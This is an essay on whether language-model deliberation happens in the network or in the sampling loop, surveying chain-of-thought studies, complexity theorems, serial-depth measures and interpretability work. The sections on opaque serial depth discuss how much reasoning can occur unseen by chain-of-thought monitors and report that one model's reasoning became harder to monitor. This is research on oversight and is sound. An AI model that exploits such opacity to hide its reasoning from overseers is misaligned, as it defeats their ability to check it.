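# Where deliberation happens in a language model: in the network, or in the loop of network, context and sampler

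## Deliberation and the claim that it belongs to a loop

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given a passage, the network produces a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. A short program picks one candidate, adds it to the passage and runs the network again on the longer passage. Many such systems write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these can look like deliberation, with options listed and compared before one becomes the answer. Researchers disagree about where in the system the reasoning happens. On one account, the network does all of it. On another, any deliberation belongs to the whole cycle of network, text and selection. This second account borrows from the extended-mind thesis in philosophy, the idea that notebooks and tools can be parts of a person's thinking.

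### How a language model writes

The unit of text that a model reads and writes is the token, a word or a piece of one. A forward pass is one run of the network over the text so far, and it ends in a probability for every possible next token. The context is all the text that the network can read at that step: the user's question, any instructions, and whatever the model has already written. A separate procedure, the sampler, picks one token from the probabilities. Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, set out the cycle in pseudocode for the transformer, the network design behind the GPT models. Without the bookkeeping it has three lines:

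1. *p* ← network(*x*). Run the network on the context *x* to get the probabilities *p* for the next token.
2. *y* ← sample(*p*). Pick one token *y* according to those probabilities.
3. *x* ← *x* + *y*. Add the token to the end of the context and go back to line 1.

The program stops after a set number of tokens or when the sampler picks a token that marks the end. The network's parameters, the numbers set by training, stay the same throughout. Each round adds one token to the context, and that token is the network's only new input.

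The same loop produces an answer and any steps that come before it, so a model can work out a result in writing. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to do this in what they called a scratchpad. To add 29 and 57, for instance, the model wrote that 9 and 7 give 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2, 5 and the carried 1 give 8, before writing 86. They used a scratchpad because a network with a fixed number of layers cannot spend more computation on a harder problem if it has to answer in one pass. When they trained a model to evaluate polynomials, accuracy was 31.8% without the scratchpad and 50.7% with it.

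Soon afterwards, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reported a similar effect with no extra training. When the context included eight worked examples with the reasoning written out, a large enough model imitated the format. The score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, rose from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a collection of mathematical word problems. The paper called the intermediate steps a chain of thought, a name that is still used. Some developers now train models to write such steps whatever the question. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) treats the prompted and trained versions together because the tokens serve the same function in both.

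### What counts as deliberating

Long addition in a scratchpad takes several steps, but it would be odd to call it deliberation, since it never involves choosing between courses of action. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, addressed this difference in *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?* (1996). He suggested that the human mind combines three sorts of control, which may have evolved at different times.

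Reactive control is the simplest kind. Each response happens as soon as its triggering condition holds, unless another reactive mechanism inhibits it. Insects may work entirely this way. A reactive system can be fast, learn, and resolve conflicts between competing responses, but it cannot build representations of several possible actions, evaluate them and choose between them before acting.

That becomes a handicap when the agent has no response ready for a situation. It then has to assemble a new combination of actions, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly. A plan that takes K choices from N kinds of component can have roughly N<sup>K</sup> forms. Trying them all in the world would be slow and often dangerous. Deliberative control lets the agent try them in a model instead. To do this, the agent needs a memory in which it can create temporary structures, such as alternative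 plans, and hold them for comparison before it selects one. Sloman calls this "the core difference between a deliberative and a purely reactive system."

Meta-management, the remaining sort, monitors and steers deliberation. It might detect that the agent is wasting time on a problem it cannot solve, or that a quicker method is available. Sloman (2008) explains in *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems* that "management" is meant to cover control as well as monitoring. In the earlier paper, Sloman treats this layer as optional and conjectures that many animals deliberate without it. Chains of thought sometimes contain sentences that look like meta-management, such as "I need to reconsider this approach". Levy and colleagues warn that such a phrase might function inside the model as a code for something else.

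Sloman (2004), in *What Are Emotion Theories About?*, reports meeting people who used "deliberative" more loosely, for any component that evaluates two possibilities and selects one, including a neural network in which the strongest activation wins. Sloman prefers to call these "proto-deliberative" and keeps "deliberative" for mechanisms that can consider and compare alternative multi-step actions, using a notation in which the meanings of the parts combine to give the meaning of the whole. Sloman adds that no single boundary is correct, and that people only need to agree on which one they are using.

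This working definition of deliberation follows Sloman's core distinction between deliberative and reactive mechanisms. To deliberate is to form representations of options, evaluate them, and let the evaluation determine what one concludes or does. A reactive mechanism maps its present input to a response without building and comparing alternatives. The definition is wider than Sloman's account because the options may be conclusions as well as actions. It does not specify what the options are made of or where they are located.

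Two remarks in Sloman's 1996 paper make that openness reasonable. First, Sloman says that the processes which create, compare and select plans may themselves consist of reactive mechanisms, provided these operate on an internal world of temporary structures. So a system made of many forward passes might deliberate even if each pass were purely reactive. Second, he says that people working out a chess move often keep their eyes on the pieces, so that the board holds part of what they would otherwise have to remember, while stronger players can do the same work without looking. These remarks show that Sloman, whose notion of deliberation was fairly strict, saw no difficulty in building it from simple parts or in letting some of its memory lie outside the head. Neither remark was about language models or shows that they deliberate.

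The definition also keeps a chain of thought from counting as deliberation merely because it is long. According to *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of prompting methods, neither chains of thought nor scratchpads maintain alternative candidate states. Tree-of-Thoughts prompting, a later method, added this ability. The survey is describing what each method guarantees. A model can still list several options in an ordinary chain of thought, which makes them all available in the context to compare.

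### A route worked through the loop

A driver leaves home, H, visits shops P, Q and R in some order and returns home. Along the direct roads the distances are HP 5, HQ 9, HR 8, PQ 4, PR 10 and QR 3. The shops can come in six orders, but a tour is as long as the same tour driven backwards, which leaves three to compare. Suppose that a model receives the distances, with a request for the shortest tour, and writes these six lines:

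| Line | What the model writes | Earlier text that the line draws on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tours: H-P-Q-R-H, H-P-R-Q-H, H-Q-P-R-H | the question |
| 2 | H-P-Q-R-H: 5 + 4 + 3 + 8 = 20 | line 1 for the tour, the question for the distances |
| 3 | H-P-R-Q-H: 5 + 10 + 3 + 9 = 27 | line 1 and the question |
| 4 | H-Q-P-R-H: 9 + 4 + 10 + 8 = 31 | line 1 and the question |
| 5 | Smallest total: 20 | the totals in lines 2, 3 and 4 |
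| 6 | Answer: H-P-Q-R-H | line 5 for the total, line 2 for the tour that has it |

When the model has written line 2 up to the equals sign, the network processes the question, line 1 and the unfinished sum, and gives a high probability to the token "20". The sampler picks it and the program adds it to the context. Many rounds later, when the model is writing line 5, the network's input includes that "20", along with 27 and 31. The options are formed in line 1 and evaluated in lines 2 to 4, and the evaluation determines the answer in lines 5 and 6.

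An unlucky draw shows how later lines can depend on earlier ones. If the sampler had picked "30" at the end of line 2, the written totals would be 30, 27 and 31, and a model that relied on its own lines would recommend H-P-R-Q-H, at 27. But the network could also ignore lines 2 to 5 and work out line 6 from the question, because every pass can read the whole context. The table's last column lists what each line draws on if the computation follows the steps in the text, and only experiments can show whether it does.

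A case this small may not need the loop at all. A network might add up the three tours and compare them within a single forward pass, then produce H-P-Q-R-H without writing any intermediate steps. It might even find that tour without comparing tours. A driver who always heads for the nearest unvisited shop goes from H to P, Q, R and home, and covers 20, the shortest possible distance, without considering a second tour. Following that rule means comparing possible next steps, which is close to what Sloman calls proto-deliberative. Sloman points out that a suitably trained system without deliberation can behave like a deliberative one if it stores enough special cases. The right answer alone therefore shows very little about how the system reached it. Shortcuts like these are less likely to work on longer trips, but listing every tour, as the table does, also becomes impractical. Ten shops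 allow 1,814,400 distinct tours, so any system that deliberates about them has to pick a few to compare.

### Two views of the same mechanism

On the loop view, the whole loop deliberates about the driver's route, including its forward passes, its sampler and its growing text. On the network view, any deliberation happens in the network alone. Both sides can accept the three-line algorithm and every row of the table, but they disagree about the "20" in line 2. The loop view treats writing that number and reading it back as stages of the deliberation, while the network view treats the number as a tool the network deliberates with or a record of what it has already worked out. Philosophers call this a question of constitution, meaning whether something is part of a process or merely causes or helps it.

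The loop view has no canonical statement, but Levy and colleagues come closest to one. They ask the reader to imagine working on a problem in a room with a whiteboard, where every ten seconds the reader's memory resets to what it was on entering the room. In each interval the reader can study the board and add one word, so progress is possible only because of what is on the board. Similarly, they argue, only the tokens carry information from one cycle of a language model to the next, whereas a person's scratch paper supplements a memory that would persist anyway. If S<sub>k</sub> is the text after *k* cycles and M is the model, then S<sub>k+1</sub> = S<sub>k</sub> ⊕ M(S<sub>k</sub>), where ⊕ means adding to the end. This M includes the sampler, because they treat the random seed as another input. That simplification suits an account of what the tokens do, but it obscures the sampler, which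 is a separate component in the loop view.

They also do not claim that the loop deliberates. They say the tokens are an important part of the process that leads to the answer, but not the computation itself. Their example is a program that computes each Catalan number, part of a sequence used in counting problems, from the ones before it. To reach 42, the program needs the earlier values 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14, but that list is not the calculation. A defender of the network view can accept all of this. If the work happens between the entries on the whiteboard, the person in the room, who stands for the network, is the obvious candidate for doing it.

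Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, comes nearest to stating the network view. Wang argues that researchers should by default look for reasoning in latent-state trajectories, the paths that the network's internal activity follows as it carries intermediate commitments towards an answer. Wang calls the written chain "only a partial interface", which sometimes reflects those commitments and sometimes disturbs them. Wang presents this as a working hypothesis and allows exceptions, mainly tasks designed so that the answer must depend on the written steps. This is a thesis about what to study, and not quite the claim that the network alone deliberates. Wang's trajectories can span many positions in the text, and when the model is generating that text, each new position begins with a token that the sampler picked, so such a trajectory repeatedly passes through the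 rest of the loop.

The loop view is about models that write out their intermediate steps, so some systems fall outside the dispute. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) covers designs that carry out several steps of inference in the network's hidden state without writing anything down. These designs are attractive because a hidden state can carry far more information than a token. The survey estimates about 15 bits for a token and about 40,960 for a hidden state made of 2,560 sixteen-bit numbers. If such a system deliberates between one written token and the next, it does so without the text, and the loop view does not apply to those steps.

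### Three claims that are easily confused

Saying that the loop matters to a model's reasoning can mean that the loop causes better answers, that it best explains them, or that it is what deliberates. Evidence for one of these claims does not necessarily support another.

The causal claim has the most direct support, including PaLM's jump on GSM8K. Wei and colleagues also ran a control in which the model gave its answer first and its reasoning afterwards. The model did about as well as with no reasoning, so the steps helped only if they came before the answer. Reasoning first does not always help. The 8-billion-parameter version of LaMDA, another Google model, scored 3.2% on GSM8K without a chain of thought and 1.6% with one. Nye and colleagues trained models on a few hundred programming tasks and asked them to predict what a program would output. The models were right 10% of the time when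 they predicted the output directly and 5% of the time when they used a scratchpad.

It is harder to establish whether the loop best explains the improvement when there is one. Wang accepts that a chain of thought can help, and asks "what such help is evidence of". A model that writes more steps has more meaningful text to read, passes through more internal states and performs more computation in sequence, and any of these could explain the improvement. Wei and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of computation by having models write a row of dots in place of the reasoning. The dots brought almost no benefit, which is evidence that extra computation alone does not explain the improvement in the models they tested. However, Wang cites later work in which meaningless filler preserved much of the gain on some tasks. A cleaner test would keep the amount of computation fixed and change only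 the meaning of a written step, but Wang finds that most existing studies do not do this.

The constitutive claim, that the loop is what deliberates, could be false even if the other two were true. In a further experiment, Wei and colleagues had a separate Python program recalculate the sums in finished chains of thought and carry the corrected values forward. This raised the score of UL2, a model with 20 billion parameters, from 12.5% to 28.3% on one set of word problems. The calculator caused better answers, and no explanation of the gain could leave it out. But the scores don't show whether it became part of a reasoner or remained a device that corrected a reasoner's slips. The constitutive claim could also be true where the causal claim is false. People sometimes talk themselves into a worse choice than their first impulse, but they have still deliberated. Likewise, if a loop can deliberate,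 the small LaMDA model may have deliberated badly.

Besides benchmark results, a defender of the loop view therefore needs a rule for telling when something that contributes to a process is also part of it. Philosophers of the extended mind have proposed such rules for notebooks and other tools, but critics have disputed them.

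## What one pass through the network can do

The view that the network does all the deliberating depends on how much a forward pass can do before the sampler picks a token, because the network computes only during forward passes. A pass performs many operations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence. This is the main theoretical reason to expect that a model must write out intermediate steps to complete long chains of reasoning. But models have become better at completing short chains in a single pass, and in experiments, one model represented a rhyme word before writing the line that ended with it.

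### Up through the layers and forward along the text

A transformer begins a pass by turning each token into a vector, a list of numbers that had 768 entries in the first GPT model. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, each with two main parts. The first part, attention, moves information between positions in the text. It compares each position's vector with the others, converts the comparisons into weights, and uses those weights to add up information from the other positions. The second part, a small network called a multilayer perceptron, works on each position separately. Each part adds its result to the vector it started from, so every position keeps a running total through the layers, which researchers call the residual stream. After the final layer, the vector at the last position determines the probabilities for the next token.

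Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, traced this process through the twelve layers of the first GPT model. Klein gave the model the input "when lions eat humans they get a bad" and decoded the vectors after every layer to find the top token at each position. At the last position, the top token was still "bad" after seven layers. It became "taste" at the eighth and "feeling" at the twelfth.

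Models that generate text also apply a mask to attention, so each position can draw on earlier positions but not later ones. Klein calls the result substring invariance, meaning that the outputs for the first n positions are almost the same whether or not anything follows them. In symbols, T(X[n]) ≈ T(X)[n], where T is the transformer, X is the input and X[n] is its first n positions. For example, the network processes "When lions eat humans" in almost the same way on its own as at the start of a longer sentence.

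The network's computation can be drawn as a grid, with tokens running from left to right and layers stacked from bottom to top. Attention in each layer reads what the layer below has produced, at the same position or further left, so information can move up and, as it does, jump any distance to the right. It cannot move left, because the mask prevents it, or down, because no layer sends its output to a lower one. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) builds its analysis on this pattern. A result worked out in layer 20 is available to layer 21 but not to layer 5. It can get back to the bottom only if the sampler picks a token that expresses it, since that token enters the next pass at the lowest layer.

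### Why the number of dependent steps has a limit

If each step of a thousand-step calculation needs the result of the one before, a single pass has to do the steps in sequence, within a limited number of layers. A longer text allows more work in parallel, but it does not add layers.

Complexity theorists make this precise with circuits. A circuit breaks a calculation into simple operations, called gates, with wires that carry results from one gate to the next and never loop back. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output. This is roughly how long the calculation would take with a separate processor for every gate, so depth measures the work that more parallel processing can't speed up.

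Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind summarise the main results. A circuit can compute the same function as a transformer with a fixed number of layers and an input of n tokens. Depending on the assumptions, the circuit's depth either stays constant as n grows or grows only as fast as log n. One assumption is how many inputs a gate may have. Adding n numbers takes one step if a gate can take them all as inputs, and about log<sub>2</sub> n steps if it can take only two. Other assumptions concern numerical precision and the form of attention. For example, a 2022 theorem by Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith covers "saturated" transformers, in which attention divides its weight evenly among the best-matching positions.

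These results matter for deliberation because, under widely believed conjectures, circuits of logarithmic depth cannot solve some problems that an ordinary program can solve in a reasonable time. One such problem is planning in a Markov decision process, where an agent chooses a series of actions whose outcomes are partly random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in a single pass. But the conjectures remain unproved, and the results describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they do not determine how large a planning problem has to be before a particular network fails.

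A task can also need fewer dependent steps than it appears to. Klein discusses work by Liu and colleagues on automata, simple machines that read symbols one at a time and change state as they go. One machine enters state A whenever it reads 0 and state B whenever it reads 1. It takes a hundred steps to read a hundred symbols, but a parallel system can find all hundred states at once by replacing each symbol with the matching letter. Liu and colleagues call this a shortcut and show that many automata have one. Others probably have no shortcut that works on inputs of every length with a fixed number of layers. The textbook example is tracking five cups while someone swaps them.

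Comparing options is often highly parallel too. The driver with ten shops to visit has 1,814,400 possible tours, each with 11 legs. A circuit that added the legs of every tour in pairs would have all the totals after 4 steps. Comparing the totals in pairs would take 21 more, bringing the count to 25, plus a few to keep track of which tour has which total. The circuit would need about 20 million gates, and there is no reason to think training would produce anything like it. But the example shows that comparing many options does not in itself require much depth. Depth becomes a problem when the result of one comparison determines what to consider next.

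### Opaque serial depth

Counting layers is a crude way to measure how much sequential work a pass can do, because designers disagree about what counts as a layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use circuit depth instead. They allow gates that combine two numbers, for example by adding them or taking the larger, and gates that apply a function to one number. The depth of a network f is then

Depth(f) = min<sub>C</sub> max<sub>P</sub> length(P),

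where C ranges over the circuits that compute f and P over the paths through each circuit. The number of gates may grow only polynomially with the number of parameters in the network. Without that restriction, a giant table of answers to every possible input would count as a shallow circuit.

Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth of any stretch of computation between points marked as interpretable. In an ordinary language model, these points are the tokens. The model produces each token from earlier tokens in one pass, so its opaque serial depth is the depth of a single pass over the longest text it can handle, no matter how much it writes.

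Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impractical, but any circuit that computes the right function gives an upper bound on its depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Part of the network | Operations in sequence | Steps |
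|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | multiply by a weight (1), ReLU (1) | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | multiply (1), add four products in pairs (2), ReLU (1) | 4 |
| Output | multiply (1), add four products in pairs (2) | 3 |
| Total | | 9 |

The four units in a layer work at the same time, so widening a layer adds steps only to the sums. With eight units in each hidden layer, both sums would take three steps instead of two, and the total would rise to 11.

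The same method gives bounds for Gemma 3, a family of Google models with public parameters. For the version with 1 billion parameters, the bound is 4370 + 8 log<sub>2</sub> T steps, where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the maximum length of 32,768 tokens, this comes to 4,490 steps. The 27-billion-parameter version has a bound of 11,662 steps at its own maximum length, and doubling that length would add only 20 steps.

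For transformers in general, opaque serial depth grows in proportion to L(log T + log D), where L is the number of layers and D is the length of each vector. Other designs behave very differently:

| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in text | L(log T + log D) | every token ends an opaque path |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D | a path can take an extra step at each token |
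| Transformer that feeds its final vector back in place of a token, for T<sub>cot</sub> steps | L T<sub>cot</sub> (log T + log D) | a path can run through all of those passes |
| Model with a lasting memory that people cannot read | no limit in terms of L, T and D | each stored item can build on earlier ones |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what counts as interpretable takes judgement. They stop at tokens because people can read them, which gives an overseer something to check. This leaves open whether the tokens are part of the reasoner. The measure shows how far a computation can go before it has to pass through text, which is compatible with both the loop view and the network view.

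### How deep recent models are

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a firmer rule for what ends an opaque path. Under this rule, a path ends at a point where the model learned in pretraining to produce human-understandable material, provided its developers have not since expanded the range of possible outputs or modified the model to treat those outputs as another kind of data. The group, mostly at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls the resulting measure NLS depth. Anyone who knows the model's design and training plan can work it out before training starts. However, NLS depth does not reflect some changes that matter to a reader. For example, it stays the same if later training turns the model's chain of thought into gibberish.

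Sheffield and colleagues also allow a gate to compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so that more work fits into one step. For a standard transformer they give the approximation

NLS depth ≈ L(4⌈log<sub>2</sub> D⌉ + ⌈log<sub>2</sub> T⌉ + 17),

where the brackets mean rounding up. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model has 26 layers and vectors of length 1,152, so the formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976. Their detailed count is 1,954. Of the 26 layers, 22 attend only to the nearest 512 tokens and take 73 steps each, the other 4 take 79 each, and producing the token takes 32. This is less than half the earlier figure of 4,490 for the same model. Absolute numbers therefore mean little unless the accounting is the same, and Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies with secret designs report depth as a multiple of a public model's.

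By this measure, no open-source model that reasons in text exceeds a depth of 17,000. Depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters active in a pass, and on current trends it would double every three to four years. Two Chinese models stand out for their depth. Kimi-K3 owes its extra depth to a different form of attention, which Sheffield and colleagues consider somewhat concerning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeatedly rescales small groups of 16 numbers, which adds 12,200 steps over its 61 layers. Those steps use no learned parameters and could not carry out any interesting reasoning, so Sheffield and colleagues treat the high figure as a flaw in the measure.

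The depth of closed models is harder to establish. In September 2026, reports that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth" alarmed AI safety experts (Kahn, 2026). A model with recurrent depth runs some of its layers several times in each pass. Running 60 layers twice gives about the same depth as 120 ordinary layers, so the technique need not make a model unusually deep, but it makes depth easy to increase. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of its frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Sheffield and colleagues point out that Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it, if those were no deeper than GPT-4.

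They also note that Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models. They call the cause unclear but think greater depth may have contributed. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka disagrees in an essay published in Chinese by 机器之心 as *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*. Raschka sees no evidence that looping is responsible, and thinks reasoning gets shorter because stronger models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. That would explain why the chains of thought are shorter, but not necessarily why they are less informative.

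### What models can answer at once

We can infer little about what a trained model does in one pass from the upper limit of thousands of elementary operations. Researchers test what it can do by asking questions that require several facts in sequence and forcing the model to answer immediately. For example, naming the element whose atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death takes two hops, first to his age, 86, and then to element 86, radon.

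A correct answer may come from memory. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "United States" because the actor's name and the country often appeared together in its training data, or because that answer is a good guess. Yang and colleagues excluded questions where the name and the answer might have appeared together.

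*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports a stricter test that used invented facts to rule out memorised answers. Models including GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with one they already knew. The successes are strong evidence of inference without written steps. A possible reason for the failures is that information flows only one way through the layers, so the network has to recall the first fact early enough to leave layers for the second, and the second has to be retrievable in those later layers. Training on a few invented facts may not store them in the right layers.

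Models now do much better with known facts. For *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) designed questions on which guessing the most common answer would score below 5%. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop ones correctly. Gemini 3 Pro, then a recent Google model, reached 60% and 34%. No model did much better than chance with four hops. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off, so Greenblatt supplied the start of its response and marked any answer that came with reasoning as wrong. Greenblatt sees a small chance that some reasoning went unreported and inflated the scores.

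Gemini's scores also depended on filler. Before answering, the model received the numbers from 1 to 300, which were irrelevant to the question. Without them, its scores were 46% and 18%. In an earlier post, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), Greenblatt found that filler raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on competition mathematics from 45% to 51%. Models released before 2024 had not benefited from filler, which fits Wei and colleagues' result with dots. Filler makes the grid wider but adds no layers, so the newer models must be gaining from extra parallel work.

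Other results from Greenblatt separate parallel work from sequential work more clearly. When asked for the sum of two facts, such as the atomic number of uranium and Euler's age at death, Opus 4.5 got 85.7% right and Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0%. When asked for the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, they got 7.3% and 36.0%. A model can recall the two numbers in parallel, but it cannot name the element until it has the total. Recall also seems to be a large part of the difficulty. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the context and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 made no mistakes on questions with two or three hops and got more than 75% right on those with four.

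### Planning a rhyme

Test scores do not show how a pass reaches its answer, so Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They identified features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and mapped which features influence which others. When the model had to give the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found an intermediate step that represented "Texas" before the answer "Austin". They could also manipulate that step, which matters because a feature that merely accompanies a computation is easy to mistake for part of it.

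Their best-known example is a couplet. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that the model identifies candidate rhymes before it starts the second line, although Anthropic had guessed that it would write word by word with little forethought. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* describes two interventions. When the researchers suppressed a feature for words that rhyme with "it", the line ended with "jaguar", which makes sense but does not rhyme. When they suppressed only "rabbit", the line ended with "habit", the next most favoured candidate.

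This is the best evidence so far for the network view. The model represents the last word of the line before it writes any of the line, and interfering with that representation changes what the model writes. The plan must also persist across the several passes needed to write the line. Later passes can read it through attention, from the stored results of earlier ones, although none of the words before "rabbit" states the plan.

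### Whether any of this is deliberation

The Dallas example is two-step inference. It gives no evidence that the network compares alternatives, so it does not meet the working definition of deliberation.

The couplet comes closer to deliberation because the network represents more than one option, favours some more strongly than others, and uses the favourite to shape the line. But the interventions do not show that it compares "rabbit" with "habit". Each word might simply become active to the extent that it fits the first line, with the more active word being selected. Sloman calls that kind of selection proto-deliberative. If it were enough for deliberation, every pass would deliberate, because every pass ends by giving some tokens higher probabilities than others.

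Sloman's stricter usage also requires a structured notation for multi-step options, and Klein gives a reason to doubt that one pass can support such a notation. Klein classifies formats by the operations they allow and by what those operations leave unchanged. A set has no order, a list has a single order, and a tree or a graph has richer structure. According to Klein, human language processing needs that richer structure, while transformers support lists at most.

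A transformer without a mask cannot distinguish "cats eat fish" from "fish eat cats" unless its input vectors include information about position, because shuffling the inputs only shuffles the outputs in the same way. A mask supplies an order, but it also prevents later words from changing how the network has processed earlier ones. Klein contrasts "To fish, you need a rod" with "To fish, you are a giant". Only the words after "fish" show whether it is a verb or a noun, and the network cannot use them to revise its vector for "fish".

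Klein concedes that this argument is not conclusive. A later position could represent the whole structure up to that point, but it would have to hold more and more as the text grew, and Klein sees no obvious way for a transformer to do this. A small problem might require much less, since the last position would need to represent three short tours rather than the grammar of a long passage. Klein has archived the paper as an unfinished draft but stands by its general argument. Even if that argument is right, it gives the loop view little support, because the text that the loop builds up is also a list.

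So a single pass may be able to deliberate about a small problem, but these experiments have not shown one doing so. The driver with three shops would make a good test. Researchers would ask a model to name the shortest tour immediately, and look for features that represent the three totals, 20, 27 and 31. If they found those features and changed the 20 to 30, a network that had compared the totals should switch to H-P-R-Q-H, the tour whose total is 27.

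## What the growing context adds

A model that writes down its working can carry out more steps in sequence than a single pass allows, because each new token enters the network at the bottom layer. Complexity theorists have shown that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems that very shallow circuits can solve if it has to answer at once. Writing enough text first lets it solve any problem that an ordinary program can solve in a reasonable time. Besides the text, later passes read activations that earlier passes produced, and philosophers disagree about how much this link matters.

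### Five cups

Cups A, B, C, D and E stand in a row, and someone swaps them two at a time. A model reads the list of swaps and has to give the final order.

| Swap | Positions that change places | Order afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| start | | A B C D E |
| 1 | 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 2 | 2 and 5 | C E A D B |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | C E D A B |
| 4 | 1 and 5 | B E D A C |
| 5 | 2 and 4 | B A D E C |
| 6 | 3 and 5 | B A C E D |

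Suppose first that the model must answer at once, so it has only the starting order and the middle column. The obvious method is to follow the swaps one by one. Each swap then takes at least one layer, so a network with 80 layers could follow at most 80 swaps this way.

Merging the swaps in pairs is faster. Whatever cups are in the row, swaps 1 and 2 together move the cup in position 3 to position 1, the cup in position 5 to position 2, and so on, which can be written as 3 5 1 4 2. Swaps 3 and 4 come to 5 2 4 3 1, and swaps 5 and 6 to 1 4 5 2 3. The network can work out all three at the same time. It then merges 3 5 1 4 2 with 5 2 4 3 1 to get 2 5 4 1 3, and merges that with 1 4 5 2 3 to get 2 1 3 5 4, which stands for B A C E D. Six swaps take three rounds of merging, 1,000 take ten and a million take 20. So a deep network has enough layers, in principle, for any list that a person would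 type. But the number of rounds grows with the length of the list, so a long enough list needs more layers than a fixed network has.

Suppose the model writes the new order after each swap, as in the right-hand column. To write the first letter of row 4, the network has to look up swap 4 in the question, which exchanges positions 1 and 5, and copy the last letter of row 3, which is B. This takes the same few layers whether the list has six swaps or 6,000. Longer lists take more time, because each letter needs its own pass and each row depends on the row before. Six swaps need 30 letters, and 1,000 swaps need 5,000.

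### From no written steps to polynomially many

The theorems classify problems by the circuits that can solve them. TC<sup>0</sup> contains the problems solvable by circuits whose depth stays constant as the input length n grows and whose number of gates is polynomial in n. Each gate can take any number of inputs, and some gates output 1 when most of their inputs are 1. NC<sup>1</sup> allows only two inputs per gate but lets the depth grow with log n.

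Merging swaps in pairs takes about log n rounds, so the five-cup problem is in NC<sup>1</sup>. In 1986 David Barrington proved that a very shallow circuit can translate any problem in NC<sup>1</sup> into a list of rearrangements of five items. Each rearrangement takes at most four swaps, so the five-cup problem is as hard as any problem in NC<sup>1</sup>. If constant-depth circuits could track the cups, TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> would be the same class.

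Most complexity theorists believe they are different. On that assumption, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer that answers immediately cannot track five cups through lists of every length, even if its vectors are very long. It can if it first writes a number of tokens proportional to the length of the list. With four or fewer cups, it doesn't need these extra tokens, because a shortcut exists that needs only a fixed number of layers.

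Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, give a more general result. Let t(n) be the number of tokens that a transformer may write before it answers an input of n tokens, and let CoT(t(n)) be the set of problems that it can then solve. They prove that

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME*(t(n)<sup>2</sup> + n<sup>2</sup>).

TIME(t) contains the problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in a number of steps proportional to t. The asterisk allows for extra logarithmic factors. On the left, the formula means that t written tokens are enough to reproduce t steps of the machine. On the right, it means that a Turing machine can imitate the whole loop with roughly quadratic overhead, so the loop cannot do much more than that. Different values of t(n) give the following picture:

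| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> |
| about log n | still only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> |
| about n | the five-cup problem and everything else that a machine with a fixed number of states can do, but nothing that takes much more than n<sup>2</sup> time |
| about n<sup>2</sup> | also whether a series of one-way streets leads from one place to another |
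| any polynomial in n | exactly the class P, the problems that an ordinary program can solve in polynomial time |

The second row means that a short chain of thought adds almost nothing, which may be surprising. Merrill and Sabharwal had shown only that a transformer with log n tokens can solve no problems beyond those a program can solve with very little memory, though they knew of no concrete reasoning problem where so few tokens would help. Li and colleagues lowered this limit to TC<sup>0</sup> with a simple argument. If every written token is a 0 or a 1, ten tokens can form only 1,024 different chains. A circuit can include a copy of the network for every chain, check them all at once, and keep the one in which each token is what the network would have written. The number of copies doubles with each token. It stays polynomial in n if the chain has about log n tokens, but a chain of 1,000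 tokens would need 2<sup>1000</sup> copies. In this theory, a chain of thought therefore helps only when it is too long for a circuit of polynomial size to check every possible chain.

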